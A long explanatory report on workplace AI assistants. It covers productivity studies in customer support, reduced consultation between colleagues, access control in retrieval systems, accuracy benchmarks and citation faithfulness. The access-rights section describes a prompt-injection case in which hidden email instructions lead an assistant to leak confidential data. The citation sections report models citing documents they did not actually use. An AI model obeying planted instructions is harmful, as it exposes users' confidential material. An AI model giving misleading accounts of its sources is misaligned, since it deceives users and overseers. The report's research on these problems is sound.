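But the gains varied widely with skill. Agents in the least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. After two months, new agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. For the most skilled agents, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction both fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

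One would expect this pattern if the tool passed the best agents' methods to everyone else, since the best agents already knew them. But an ordinary language model might produce the same pattern, because it helps weak writers more than strong ones, and the tool did improve agents' English, especially in the Philippines. Links to documentation would also help newcomers most, and they pass on knowledge that the firm had already written down. The study did not include a version of the tool trained without the top performers' chats, so it lacks the sort of comparison that Cho and colleagues made with their tutoring guides.

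Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. The cosine similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. That is a fairly large shift, since a skilled agent's own messages from before and after getting the tool had a similarity of only 0.67. But agents who paste suggestions from the same model will write alike even if they have learned nothing.

The differences in gains across types of problem are better evidence that knowledge spread. The tool shortened chats about the most common problems by around 10%, those about moderately rare ones by 14% and those about the rarest by 11%. When the researchers held a problem's overall frequency constant, agents gained most on the problems they personally had met least often, which faster typing alone would not explain. A wage garnishment for child support, for example, might be new to one agent but familiar to several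 others, whose old chats were in the training data.

### What agents could do when the tool failed

Agents who depend on suggestions may do well without learning anything. To check this, the researchers compared the length of chats during outages with the length of chats from before the agents had the tool. The outages were caused by technical failures at the AI company and lasted from a few minutes to a few hours.

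When the tool failed, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than they had been before they started using it, but after three months they were faster even without it. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start. This is consistent with learning by imitation, since an agent who tries a suggested question sees how the customer responds.

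Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages but only 10% to 15% shorter when the tool was working, and learning doesn't explain why agents would be slower with help. Perhaps the chats during outages were simpler, or agents cut them short. The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular chat had solved the customer's problem. The agents probably did learn something, but the only evidence of it from the outages is that their chats were shorter.

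Two experiments outside customer support also found that some benefit remains after people stop using the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The experiment randomised students' access to AI but not how they used it, so those who chose to be tutored may have been keener. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants diagnosed the cause of a problem and then answered questions about it without AI. Less educated participants who had used AI for the diagnosis did modestly better on these questions,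 and neither education group did worse. The questions came right after the task, so the results can't show that any skill lasted.

### A randomised test at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a similar tool in early 2024. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job in *Generative AI in Action*. The company randomly assigned 2,895 of them an assistant for four weeks. The assistant ran on Alibaba's Qwen models and suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

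Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of chats by 1.1%. It raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But customers still came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, as often as before. The assistant didn't change the company rules that set what agents could offer. So it spread a quicker and apparently more pleasant way to reach the same outcomes.

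The weakest agents again gained most. Access to the tool raised the ratings of the lowest-rated fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28, and the top fifth's customers came back slightly more often. The direction matches what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, but the size is doubtful. Customers rate only about 15% of chats, so some agents in the bottom fifth had probably had an unlucky month and would have recovered without the tool. Yet the estimated effect is as large as the entire rise in ratings among bottom-fifth agents who had the tool, from 2.18 to 2.98, so it doesn't allow for any such recovery.

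Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the better agents' routines. When these agents used it, they replied more slowly and seemed to spend longer away in other chats, although the evidence for the latter is statistically weak. Agents in the experiment had been in the job for about four months on average, so even the better ones were fairly new to it.

Customers also changed their behaviour, sending fewer pictures and shorter messages when agents used the assistant. This saves time if the diagnosis is right, but it makes customers less likely to mention the detail that makes their case an exception.

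Losses among top performers can also affect later versions of the tool, because a firm may train them on what these employees write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that skilled agents, like others, followed suggestions more over time. If skilled agents stop working out their own solutions, later versions will have less to learn from. The study found no sign of this, since agents who started later, with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier starters. The researchers suggest that firms may need to reward people for contributing to the training data.

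### Asking the tool instead of a colleague

Alavi and colleagues worry that less contact between employees will marginalise junior staff. This is plausible, since juniors don't yet know whom to ask.

Surveys suggest that employees are asking each other less, though several come from companies with something to sell. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* covers a survey of more than 22,000 employees by MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. Among regular AI users, 74% said they now ask a chatbot things they would once have asked a colleague. In *Redesigning Work*, a survey by the HR software maker BambooHR, 35% of workers said knowledge transfer at their organisation now runs mainly through AI tools. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers delegation instead. Of 1,106 employed Americans,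 20% said AI now handles at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

In a November 2026 survey of 10,417 workers, 56% said that AI makes it feel riskier to admit they don't know something at work, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026). The share was 71% among those aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those aged 45 and over. Nearly half felt that managers and colleagues expected them to have asked AI first.

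Use.ai produced the survey. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes the company as an AI aggregation platform, so it has a commercial interest in publicity about AI at work. The age gap fits the worry about junior staff, but respondents gave their impressions of a change, and nobody measured how often they asked for help before. The survey also found that 37% had pretended to know something in the previous six months, though people did this long before chatbots.

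In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI more directly. They asked 248 American knowledge workers to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each read about ten scenarios, most of which involved AI, and rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback. Ratings averaged 0.24 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale when the scenario involved AI.

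The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a draft (0.26). The drop for looking up information was 0.12 and not statistically significant. People were least inclined to ask a colleague for that kind of help, with or without AI. An assistant that answers questions about hotel limits may therefore replace few conversations, although a newcomer might have learned from some of them which colleagues know about what.

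Participants also rated two imaginary assistants, one with only general knowledge and one that could search the company's files and messages. The type of assistant made no significant difference overall to whether they would ask a colleague. Visibility mattered more, with willingness to seek help 0.31 points higher when colleagues could see the exchange with the AI than when it was private. Some participants explained that they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch, or that colleagues could see they had already tried. This supports putting an assistant in a shared Slack or Teams channel, where a colleague can also add any exception the assistant missed.

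The experiment measured intentions, and the researchers recruited only people who used AI often and didn't distrust it. Junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers on seeking help. But there were only 21 managers, and this comparison used only the scenarios with AI, so juniors may have been less willing to ask even without AI. Chow and colleagues therefore give some support to the idea that AI reduces contact, but much less to the idea that juniors suffer most.

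### Access rights

An employee who answers a colleague's question also decides what to withhold. When a company assistant answers, that decision depends largely on access rights. Each file normally has an access control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. Before any passages reach the language model, a permission filter checks these lists and removes passages from files the person asking can't open. If the filter works, rewording the question can't extract the restricted text, because the model never received it.

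But the filter enforces the lists as they stand, and they often give too many people access. Suppose a manager saves a pay review on a shared drive and leaves it open to the whole company. Nobody reads it for years because nobody knows the folder exists. Then an employee asks the assistant what people in their grade earn, and the pay review is the closest match. The filter lets it through because every employee has permission to read it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, notes that staff in many organisations may be able to open every stored document. Employees also put personal details in files without realising that a system will later index them.

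*AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI, would have the filter check other things besides identity, such as how sensitive a document is, whether a permission has expired and why the person wants the information. It would also log the reason for each decision. The extra checks might keep the pay review out of the answer, but only if somebody had marked it as sensitive. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter in which a language model judges whether a request suits the employee's role. The filter was right 85% of the time on invented test data, which is far too low for pay records, and its developers agree that it isn't ready for use.

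Fine-tuning creates a different problem, since a filter can't remove a document from a model's weights. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a strict rule. A firm should give a fine-tuned model only to people who may open every document in its training set $D$:

$$\text{permitted users}=\bigcap_{d\in D}\mathrm{ACL}(d)$$

Here $\mathrm{ACL}(d)$ is the set of people on document $d$'s access list. If 500 people can open the travel policy, 60 the sales guide and four the pay review, the firm can share a model trained on all three with at most four people. Leaving out the pay review could raise that to 60. The firm has to choose between training the model on more documents and letting more people use it. Bhatt and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning product based on this approach.

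The paper applies the same principle to retrieval when several people are involved. If a director asks a question in a shared channel, everyone in the channel sees the reply, so the system should use only documents that all of them, not just the director, may open. Email carries a similar risk. In one of the paper's examples, Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to a message in which Bob has hidden instructions. These make the assistant encode confidential material from Alice's files in the draft, and she may send it without noticing.

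Stricter filters can also make answers less complete. If the message about the £250 exception is in a private channel, the filter will rightly hide it from employees outside that channel. They will then get the answer "£210", with no sign that an exception exists. A colleague who couldn't share the message might still have told them to ask the finance director.

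## How accurate the answers are

The answer "£210" is right for most trips but wrong for a visit to the client with the £250 exception. Whether it counts as accurate depends on which of four properties "accurate" refers to.

An answer is supported if its claims appear in a document. It is true if it matches the facts, in this case what the finance department will pay. It is current if it reflects the version of the document now in force, and complete if it includes everything the employee needs to act on it. An answer can have some of these properties without the others.

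| Answer | Supported | True | Current | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2024 policy sets a limit of £180" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The general limit is £210", to someone visiting the client | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "£210, or £250 for that client", when finance agreed £220 and somebody mistyped the amendment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "£210, or £250 for that client", as a lucky guess | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

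Checking anything beyond whether the cited sources support an answer requires someone who knows what the finance team decided, or an answer key written by such a person. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long pilot in which some of a company assistant's claims did not even match the sources it cited.

### Where errors enter

Often the right document never reaches the model, perhaps because nobody wrote it, the firm never connected the folder it sits in, or the search missed it. In other cases every fact is on file but no single passage contains them all. Amin (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Similarity Search*, using filings by American companies. An analyst might want the subsidiaries and cybersecurity risks of every company where a certain person is a director. Companies disclose directors in one kind of filing, subsidiaries in an exhibit and risks in the annual report. The surname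 in Amin's hardest question appeared in none of 5,210 risk sections, so better ranking could not have found a passage that answered it.

To solve this, Amin stored people, companies and the links between them in a separate database, which the system searches before it fetches any text. This system answered 16 of 20 questions correctly on all three attempts, compared with 3 for ordinary similarity search. Similarity search did badly even on questions about a single company, because passages about supply-chain risk read much alike whoever wrote them. The test was small, with only twenty questions and one model, but the same problem could easily arise at a firm with a separate travel policy for each country.

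The search may also return the wrong version. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how much wrong documents harm a model's answers. They turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles, then had a language model rewrite each article to support a plausible wrong answer. Five models answered 700 of the questions with no documents, with correct ones, with only altered ones, and with a mixture in which about 79% of the retrieved passages were altered in some way.

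| Model | No documents | Correct | Wrong answer stated | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 74.7% |

All five models did worse with wrong documents than with none, and the weakest fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The test also used exam questions, and what the models had learned about these subjects in training sometimes led them to reject what they read. No model has learned a particular firm's hotel limit, so it would have no basis for rejecting "£180". The results for the mixture are more encouraging. If the search returns the amendment alongside the old policy, the model at least has a chance to compare them.

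Two documents can also contradict each other while both are in force, as when a sales handbook and the travel policy give different limits. The best answer then reports the disagreement. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark of 983 examples based on real company use, tests whether systems follow instructions of this kind. One instruction is to cite both the audit report and the management report if they conflict, and to write "Data Unavailable" where figures are missing instead of estimating them.

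A model can misread documents even when it has the right ones. Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only the evidence it needed for each question about a simulated software company. They examined 50 questions on which it scored zero. In 32 cases the reasoning was flawed, in 16 the model overlooked part of the evidence, and in 2 it gave no answer. A common mistake was to assume that people who discussed an earlier release of a product had worked on it. A model could similarly misread "250 is ok for them" in the hotel message as permission for everybody.

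Finally, a tool may answer when it should decline. Choubey and colleagues included 699 questions that the simulated company's files could not answer. An agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini recognised only 6% of them as unanswerable, and one running on Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 64%. GPT-4o with no documents recognised 89%, but only because it could answer almost nothing. A high rate of declining therefore means little without the score on answerable questions.

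### How the errors combine

Suppose the search finds the right document 95% of the time, the system picks the right version 90% of the time, and the model reads the passage correctly 95% of the time. If the three steps fail independently, the share of right answers is

$$0.95\times0.90\times0.95\approx0.81$$

Nearly one answer in five is wrong, although no step fails more than one time in ten.

The 81% figure assumes that failures at each step are independent, but awkward questions may well cause trouble at several steps. The share of right answers could range from 80%, if the failures never coincide, to 90%, if they overlap as much as possible, so 81% is near the low end. A firm can avoid the assumption by measuring each step's success rate only on the questions that got through the previous steps. Multiplying those rates then gives the exact share of right answers.

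AI tools are less accurate on questions that need several documents. The full answer about hotels needs both the amendment and the chat message, and a search that finds each of them 95% of the time finds both only about 90% of the time. The share of right answers then drops to 77%.

By the same calculation, a model that never misread anything would raise the original 81% to about 86%, but picking the right version 99% of the time would raise it more, to 89%.

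### Tests on company documents

Assuming that search succeeds 95% of the time is optimistic. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) is a test built on about 512,000 documents from an imaginary AI company, Redwood Inference. Language models wrote the company's chat messages, emails, tickets and meeting transcripts from a shared set of projects and employees. The researchers then misfiled some documents and added near-duplicates with altered facts. GPT-5.4 answered 500 questions using three kinds of search: keyword matching, embedding comparison, and an agent that explored the files with command-line tools for up to ten minutes.

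| Measure | Keywords | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Facts in the answer key that the answer included | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Required documents found | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |

An answer counted as correct if it broadly agreed with the answer key and contradicted nothing in it, so keyword search could score highest on correctness even though its answers were less complete than the agent's. The hardest questions required every relevant document, and no method answered more than 40% of them correctly. All three methods declined to answer all 20 questions that had no answer in the files. This suggests that newer models are better at declining than those Choubey and colleagues tested, though 20 questions is a small sample and they may have been easier.

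Embeddings did surprisingly poorly, given that vendors present search by meaning as the advance over keywords. They lost to keyword search by 33% to 45% even on questions phrased to avoid the document's words. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models learn mostly from public text and so handle a firm's codenames and acronyms badly. This is a good reason to combine the two methods, as Microsoft does in Copilot's index.

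Sun works for Onyx, which sells a company assistant. The benchmark's web page, Onyx's *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), ranks 13 products by a stricter score that gives no credit for the facts in an incorrect answer. Onyx's own product comes first with 72.4%, followed by OpenClaw with 68.2% and OpenAI's File Search with 61.0%. Seven of the products score below 45%. A company that designs a test has many chances to favor its own product, even unintentionally, so the order of the top products deserves less trust than the wide spread in scores.

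Choubey and colleagues' benchmark, HERB, is a year older. It has 39,190 items from an imaginary firm with 530 employees, and 815 answerable questions, such as which customer has the most unresolved bugs. The best of the original systems, an agent running on GPT-4o, scored 33 out of 100. Search caused most of the errors. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25 when it had to search everything, 77 when the researchers gave it all the material on the relevant product, and 86 when they gave it only the evidence it needed.

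For *ENTLORE*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) anonymised a real company's records and translated them from Chinese. They published 2,341 documents and 907 questions, and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some answers appear in one document, some have to be combined from several, and others depend on a relation that no document states. For example, one report may record that an engineer worked on a module, and others may place that module within a project. Whether the engineer counts as a contributor to the project then depends on the company's own conventions. The table shows average accuracy across the eight models.

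| Where the answer is | Keywords | Graph of people and projects | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one document | 62.4% | 63.2% | 87.4% |
| Spread over several | 51.4% | 45.3% | 93.8% |
| Implied but never stated | 34.0% | 36.2% | 69.6% |

In *ENTLORE*, an agent that could search repeatedly got only 13.5% of the unstated relations right, fewer than a single search of the same index. Suresh and colleagues found the opposite at Microsoft. The *ENTLORE* agent could search only an index of embeddings, which did badly here too, and searching a poor index repeatedly evidently doesn't make up for its faults.

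### Later results, and the limits of invented companies

Newer models and better-organised files have raised the scores. In *Follow the Entities*, Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues (2026) used software to pick out the people, projects and products that recur in a set of documents and write a page for each, with links to every document that mentions it. An agent can follow these links instead of guessing search terms. On the 80 *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* questions that need several documents, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67% correctly with the plain files and 81% with the linked pages, which is as good as its score when given exactly the right documents. On HERB's questions about content, it scored 68 out of 100 with the linked pages, whereas none of the systems originally tested had reached 40.

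Neither pair of scores is directly comparable with scores on the original tests. Jeong and colleagues used fewer than 1% of the documents in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* and about a sixth of those in HERB, and Sun and colleagues had found that search gets worse as the collection grows. When Jeong and colleagues enlarged their *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* collection, the linked pages kept their advantage. Even with the right documents supplied, the four GPT models they tested answered only 80% to 87% of the *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* questions correctly. Some of the other answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, which Sun and colleagues treat as open to revision.

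A benchmark built on an invented company can show how well a system finds and combines what is on file, but not how often real employees fail to write things down. Sun and colleagues admit that their simulated chat threads stay on topic in a way that real ones don't. The contradictions were also planted, with the right version decided in advance. Keyword search got 18 of the 20 questions about conflicting information correct, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a chat message whose author may not have had the authority to approve £250. The hotel question depends mainly on finding the latest version of a document, and the benchmark has no category for that, which the researchers leave to future work.

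Even when a test uses real records, a firm should expect different scores on its own documents. Zheng and colleagues ran 176 of their questions on both the private originals and the published versions of the records, and the score for keyword search differed by 28 percentage points. The ranking of the systems also changed somewhat. A difference of a few points is therefore a poor reason to choose one product over another.

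### Sources of unequal authority

A signed policy normally outweighs a chat message, but similarity scores take no account of that. Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026), in *W-RAG*, point out that putting every source into one ranking also favours large collections over small ones that may matter more. Their system ranks passages separately within each source and then gives each source a share of the text that goes to the model. The share is proportional to

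$$S=0.7\,S_{\text{topic}}+0.1\,S_{\text{size}}+0.2\,S_{\text{category}}$$

where $S_{\text{topic}}$ measures how well the source covers the topics in the request, $S_{\text{size}}$ grows with the number of documents up to a cap at 200, and $S_{\text{category}}$ adds a small bonus for a match in subject area.

The test covered 100 drafting tasks, such as writing a company policy from corporate, scientific, regulatory and news sources. A language model scored each draft against a checklist of required elements, and practitioners verified the scores. The drafts met more than twice as much of the checklist as those from ordinary RAG. For policies about AI and digital media, the share rose from 25% to 78%.

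The checklist measures only coverage, so a draft can satisfy it and still be false. The formula also has no term for authority. Suppose a policy library of 20 documents and a chat archive of 10,000 messages both cover hotel limits fully. The library scores 0.75 and the archive 0.84, so the archive gets about 53% of the space. A firm can override these weights, and probably should for questions about expenses.

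A fixed rule that ranks policy documents above chat messages would also cause errors, because it would discard the £250 exception. A ranking of sources works better if it can use the author's role as well as the file type.

### Better models or better documents

AI companies keep releasing better models, so a firm might reasonably wait for one instead of paying people to organize its files. Some evidence supports this. Suresh and colleagues report that their agent answered 92% of questions correctly on FinanceBench, a benchmark about companies' financial filings. Its score was within two points of that when they supplied the right evidence, so better search could hardly improve it. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 also resisted wrong documents far more often than the other four models.

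Legal research tools are a useful case because their vendors have a large collection that professional editors keep up to date, which most firms lack. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The figure for GPT-4 without a legal database was 43%. Well-kept documents helped, but with the models of the time they didn't prevent these errors. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that several newer legal tools, and ChatGPT, scored higher than a group of lawyers on research questions, though neither vendor in the Stanford study took part.

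The evidence that accuracy depends on the documents is just as strong. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered 98.6% of Yang and colleagues' questions correctly when given correct documents, while Opus 4.6 answered 74.7% correctly when given wrong ones. A model's general knowledge was a poor guide to how accurate it would be with wrong documents. Qwen3-32B answered more of the questions correctly than Opus before seeing any documents, but its accuracy fell much further. If finance changes the hotel limit in a meeting and nobody records it, no model can find the change in the files.

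In the earlier calculation, a model that searched and read perfectly would still get only 90% of answers right if it picked the wrong version of a document one time in ten. Picking the right version depends on both the model and the documents, because even a good model has to guess when there are no dates to compare. As models improve, search and reading errors should become rarer, so a larger share of the remaining errors will come from what the firm has failed to record, date or withdraw. Waiting for a better model is sensible for a firm whose documents are in order, but much less so for one with three undated versions of its travel policy.

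### Looking after the knowledge base

The most direct way to fix the £180 answer is for the firm to mark the 2024 policy as superseded from a certain date and have the search skip superseded documents unless the question is about the past. Deleting the policy would be a mistake, because someone may need to check a claim from 2025. Yang and colleagues used the same mechanism in their experiment, where they labelled every document and filtered by label before searching. The software splits documents into passages, so the label has to be on each passage as well as on the title page.

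Each document needs a named owner to apply the label. The owner of the travel policy checks at set intervals that it is still right, withdraws it when it isn't, and takes employees' reports of wrong answers. Without an owner, an old policy stays in the search results because nobody is responsible for removing it. Owners also need to check any changes an AI tool makes to the text.

Facts that change often are easier to maintain in one place. Amin argues that re-indexing every affected passage after each change is impractical, and keeps these facts in the database of links, where each link includes the number of the filing it came from. A firm could similarly keep its hotel limits in a single table that the policy, the handbook and the assistant all refer to, so finance would have to correct only one figure.

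Public benchmarks don't measure how a firm's own assistant performs, so the firm needs a test set of real questions from employees, with answers that the documents' owners have checked. Narita, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming the 'Impracticality' of RAG* that one accuracy score is not enough because it doesn't show whether the search missed the passage or the model misread it. They label 100 questions about 34 real documents by what makes each one hard, such as a calculation, scattered evidence or a complicated chart. In one example the right page is easy to find but the answer is in a small part of a figure, so a better search engine wouldn't help.

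The set of test questions has to be fairly large. If an assistant gets 81 of 100 questions right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 87%. A firm that changes its settings and sees the score rise to 84 therefore has little evidence that the change helped. The firm should repeat the test after a new model or a large batch of documents arrives, and replace outdated answers in the key.

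Some questions will still have no good answer on file, and for those the tool should decline to answer and name someone to ask. How readily it declines depends on the whole system as well as the model. Zheng and colleagues' test included questions about unstated relations. Among the answers to these questions that scored zero, 53% of those from keyword search stated that the information was missing, compared with only 6% of those from the graph. The graph was slightly more accurate on these questions, but a firm might prefer keyword search because it more often reported that it had found nothing.

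The right amount of declining depends on what an error costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth nothing, the tool should answer only when its probability of being right, $p$, satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an assistant must be right more than 80% of the time to do more good than harm. An assistant that is right 81% of the time would barely be worth consulting if it answered every question. It would be much more useful if it could identify the doubtful fifth of its answers and send the employees who asked those questions to the finance department instead.

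## Whether an answer can be traced to its source

An assistant tells an employee that the general hotel limit is £210 and links the figure to the 2026 amendment. The employee opens the link, finds £210 in the text and books a room. The link is enough to check the limit, but it doesn't show whether the model took the figure from the amendment, or who decided on £210 and why.

People who ask for the source of an answer may want any of five things.

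| What they want | In the hotel case | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation: the document the answer points to | A link to the amendment | Look at the answer |
| Support: text that bears out the claim | The sentence that sets the limit at £210 | Compare the claim with the document |
| Cause: what led the model to this answer | The amendment, or something from training | Change the document and ask again |
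| History: how the document came about | Finance revised the 2024 policy | Keep old versions and approvals |
| Credit: the person whose knowledge it was | An analyst who compared hotel prices | Record names at the time |

An answer can be traceable in one way but not in others. An assistant can cite a real document that doesn't contain the claim, a fault called citation drift. It can also cite a passage that supports the claim but that it didn't use to produce the answer. A document's history may show who typed the document but not who worked out the figure in it.

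### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to make that statement. Most earlier tests checked only for support. If someone asks for the capital of Germany and the system retrieves a page naming Berlin, the model may cite the page without having used it, because it learned the fact in training. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The output looks the same as it would if the model had used the page.

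The model writes a claim before it generates the citation. The claim is then part of the text the model is continuing, so the model is likely to cite any passage that resembles the claim.

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 2024 model that Cohere had trained to cite sources in its answers. They took a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a document the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. When the same words reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if it was on a relevant topic and 12% of the time if it was a random one.

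The 57% measures how one model responded to planted text, so it does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found much lower rates. The citation moved to the altered document for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

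Khan and Bhuyan also checked what the model cited when they planted nothing. For documents that an answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited all of them before planting and 79% to 90% after, so the high rates after planting are not evidence that planting caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for such documents without this check, so their figure is hard to interpret.

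Both experiments show that citations follow matching words, but they don't show that the answers came from training. The model may well have used the article about Ledger and cited the wrong page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where answers came from. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on its training if it repeated the original.

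Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from training. The rate depended on how far the false date was from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century, so the test partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible source. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training still had a citation.

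When Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any documents, 13.2% of its claims came from training, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't. The risk is therefore lower for the hotel limit, which no public model is likely to have learned, than for public facts that a firm's documents repeat, such as a tax allowance quoted in the travel policy. If the allowance changes and finance updates the policy, the model may still give the old figure beside a link to the new text.

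Many systems check citations with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Abbas and colleagues found that four such models were no better than chance at identifying claims that came from the answering model's training. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model that answers from training will cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true when the documents agree with what the model learned, but in their experiment the researchers had removed the original value from the passages, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result therefore also shows that these checkers can miss a changed date.

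Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what inside Llama 3.1 8B leads it to add a citation. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, copied internal values from one run to the other, and measured how this affected the model's tendency to cite. When the document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked about Uganda's capital, that tendency depended heavily on the match between the two mentions of Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing may therefore be partly separate from answering, at least in a small model on very simple questions.

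A search agent that gives better answers doesn't necessarily cite its sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, though the experiment probably couldn't have detected a change of less than about seven percentage points.

Whether an answer came from the document or from training hardly matters for a single hotel booking if the cited text supports it. It matters more to whoever maintains the assistant, because an answer from training won't change when the document does. A firm can test this by changing £210 to £230 in a separate copy of its files and asking again. If the assistant still answers "£210", the amendment was not the cause of the first answer, or at least not the only one.

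### Knowledge held in weights

When a firm fine-tunes a model on its documents, there may be no retrieved passage to cite, and the weights contain no record of where a fact came from. The model can still produce a document title that looks like a source, but it generates that title the same way it generates the rest of the answer. Researchers have tried several ways of tracing answers back to the training data.

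The simplest way to trace an answer is to look for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares an answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps those with the most unusual wording, and shows the documents that contain them. The developers warn that a match is neither evidence for the answer nor proof of what caused it. The tool also needs the complete training data, which most AI companies don't publish.

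Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in code broke the matches into short fragments common to many files, so the true source no longer ranked first. Exact matching would also be unreliable for an answer as short as "£210", which might match hundreds of expense claims.

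Influence functions are more ambitious. They estimate how an answer would change if the developers had trained the model without a particular document. For a document $z$ and an answer $q$, the score is

$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $L$ measures how improbable the model finds a text, and $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter that most. The score is high when the changes that make the document more probable also make the answer more probable. The matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the model's error on its training data varies in different directions. Calculating it exactly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use approximations.

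Documents with high influence scores may not contain the fact in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether those sentences received high influence scores. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. In an earlier study they review, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) also distinguishes documents that state a fact from documents that affect the answer, and reports that the two overlap more as models improve.

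Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a firm's situation in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a small model on invented facts, so that its answers could only have come from their documents. Tracing became harder as more documents repeated each fact. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. A firm's documents constantly repeat facts. The hotel limit, for example, might appear in the amendment, the staff handbook and a dozen emails.

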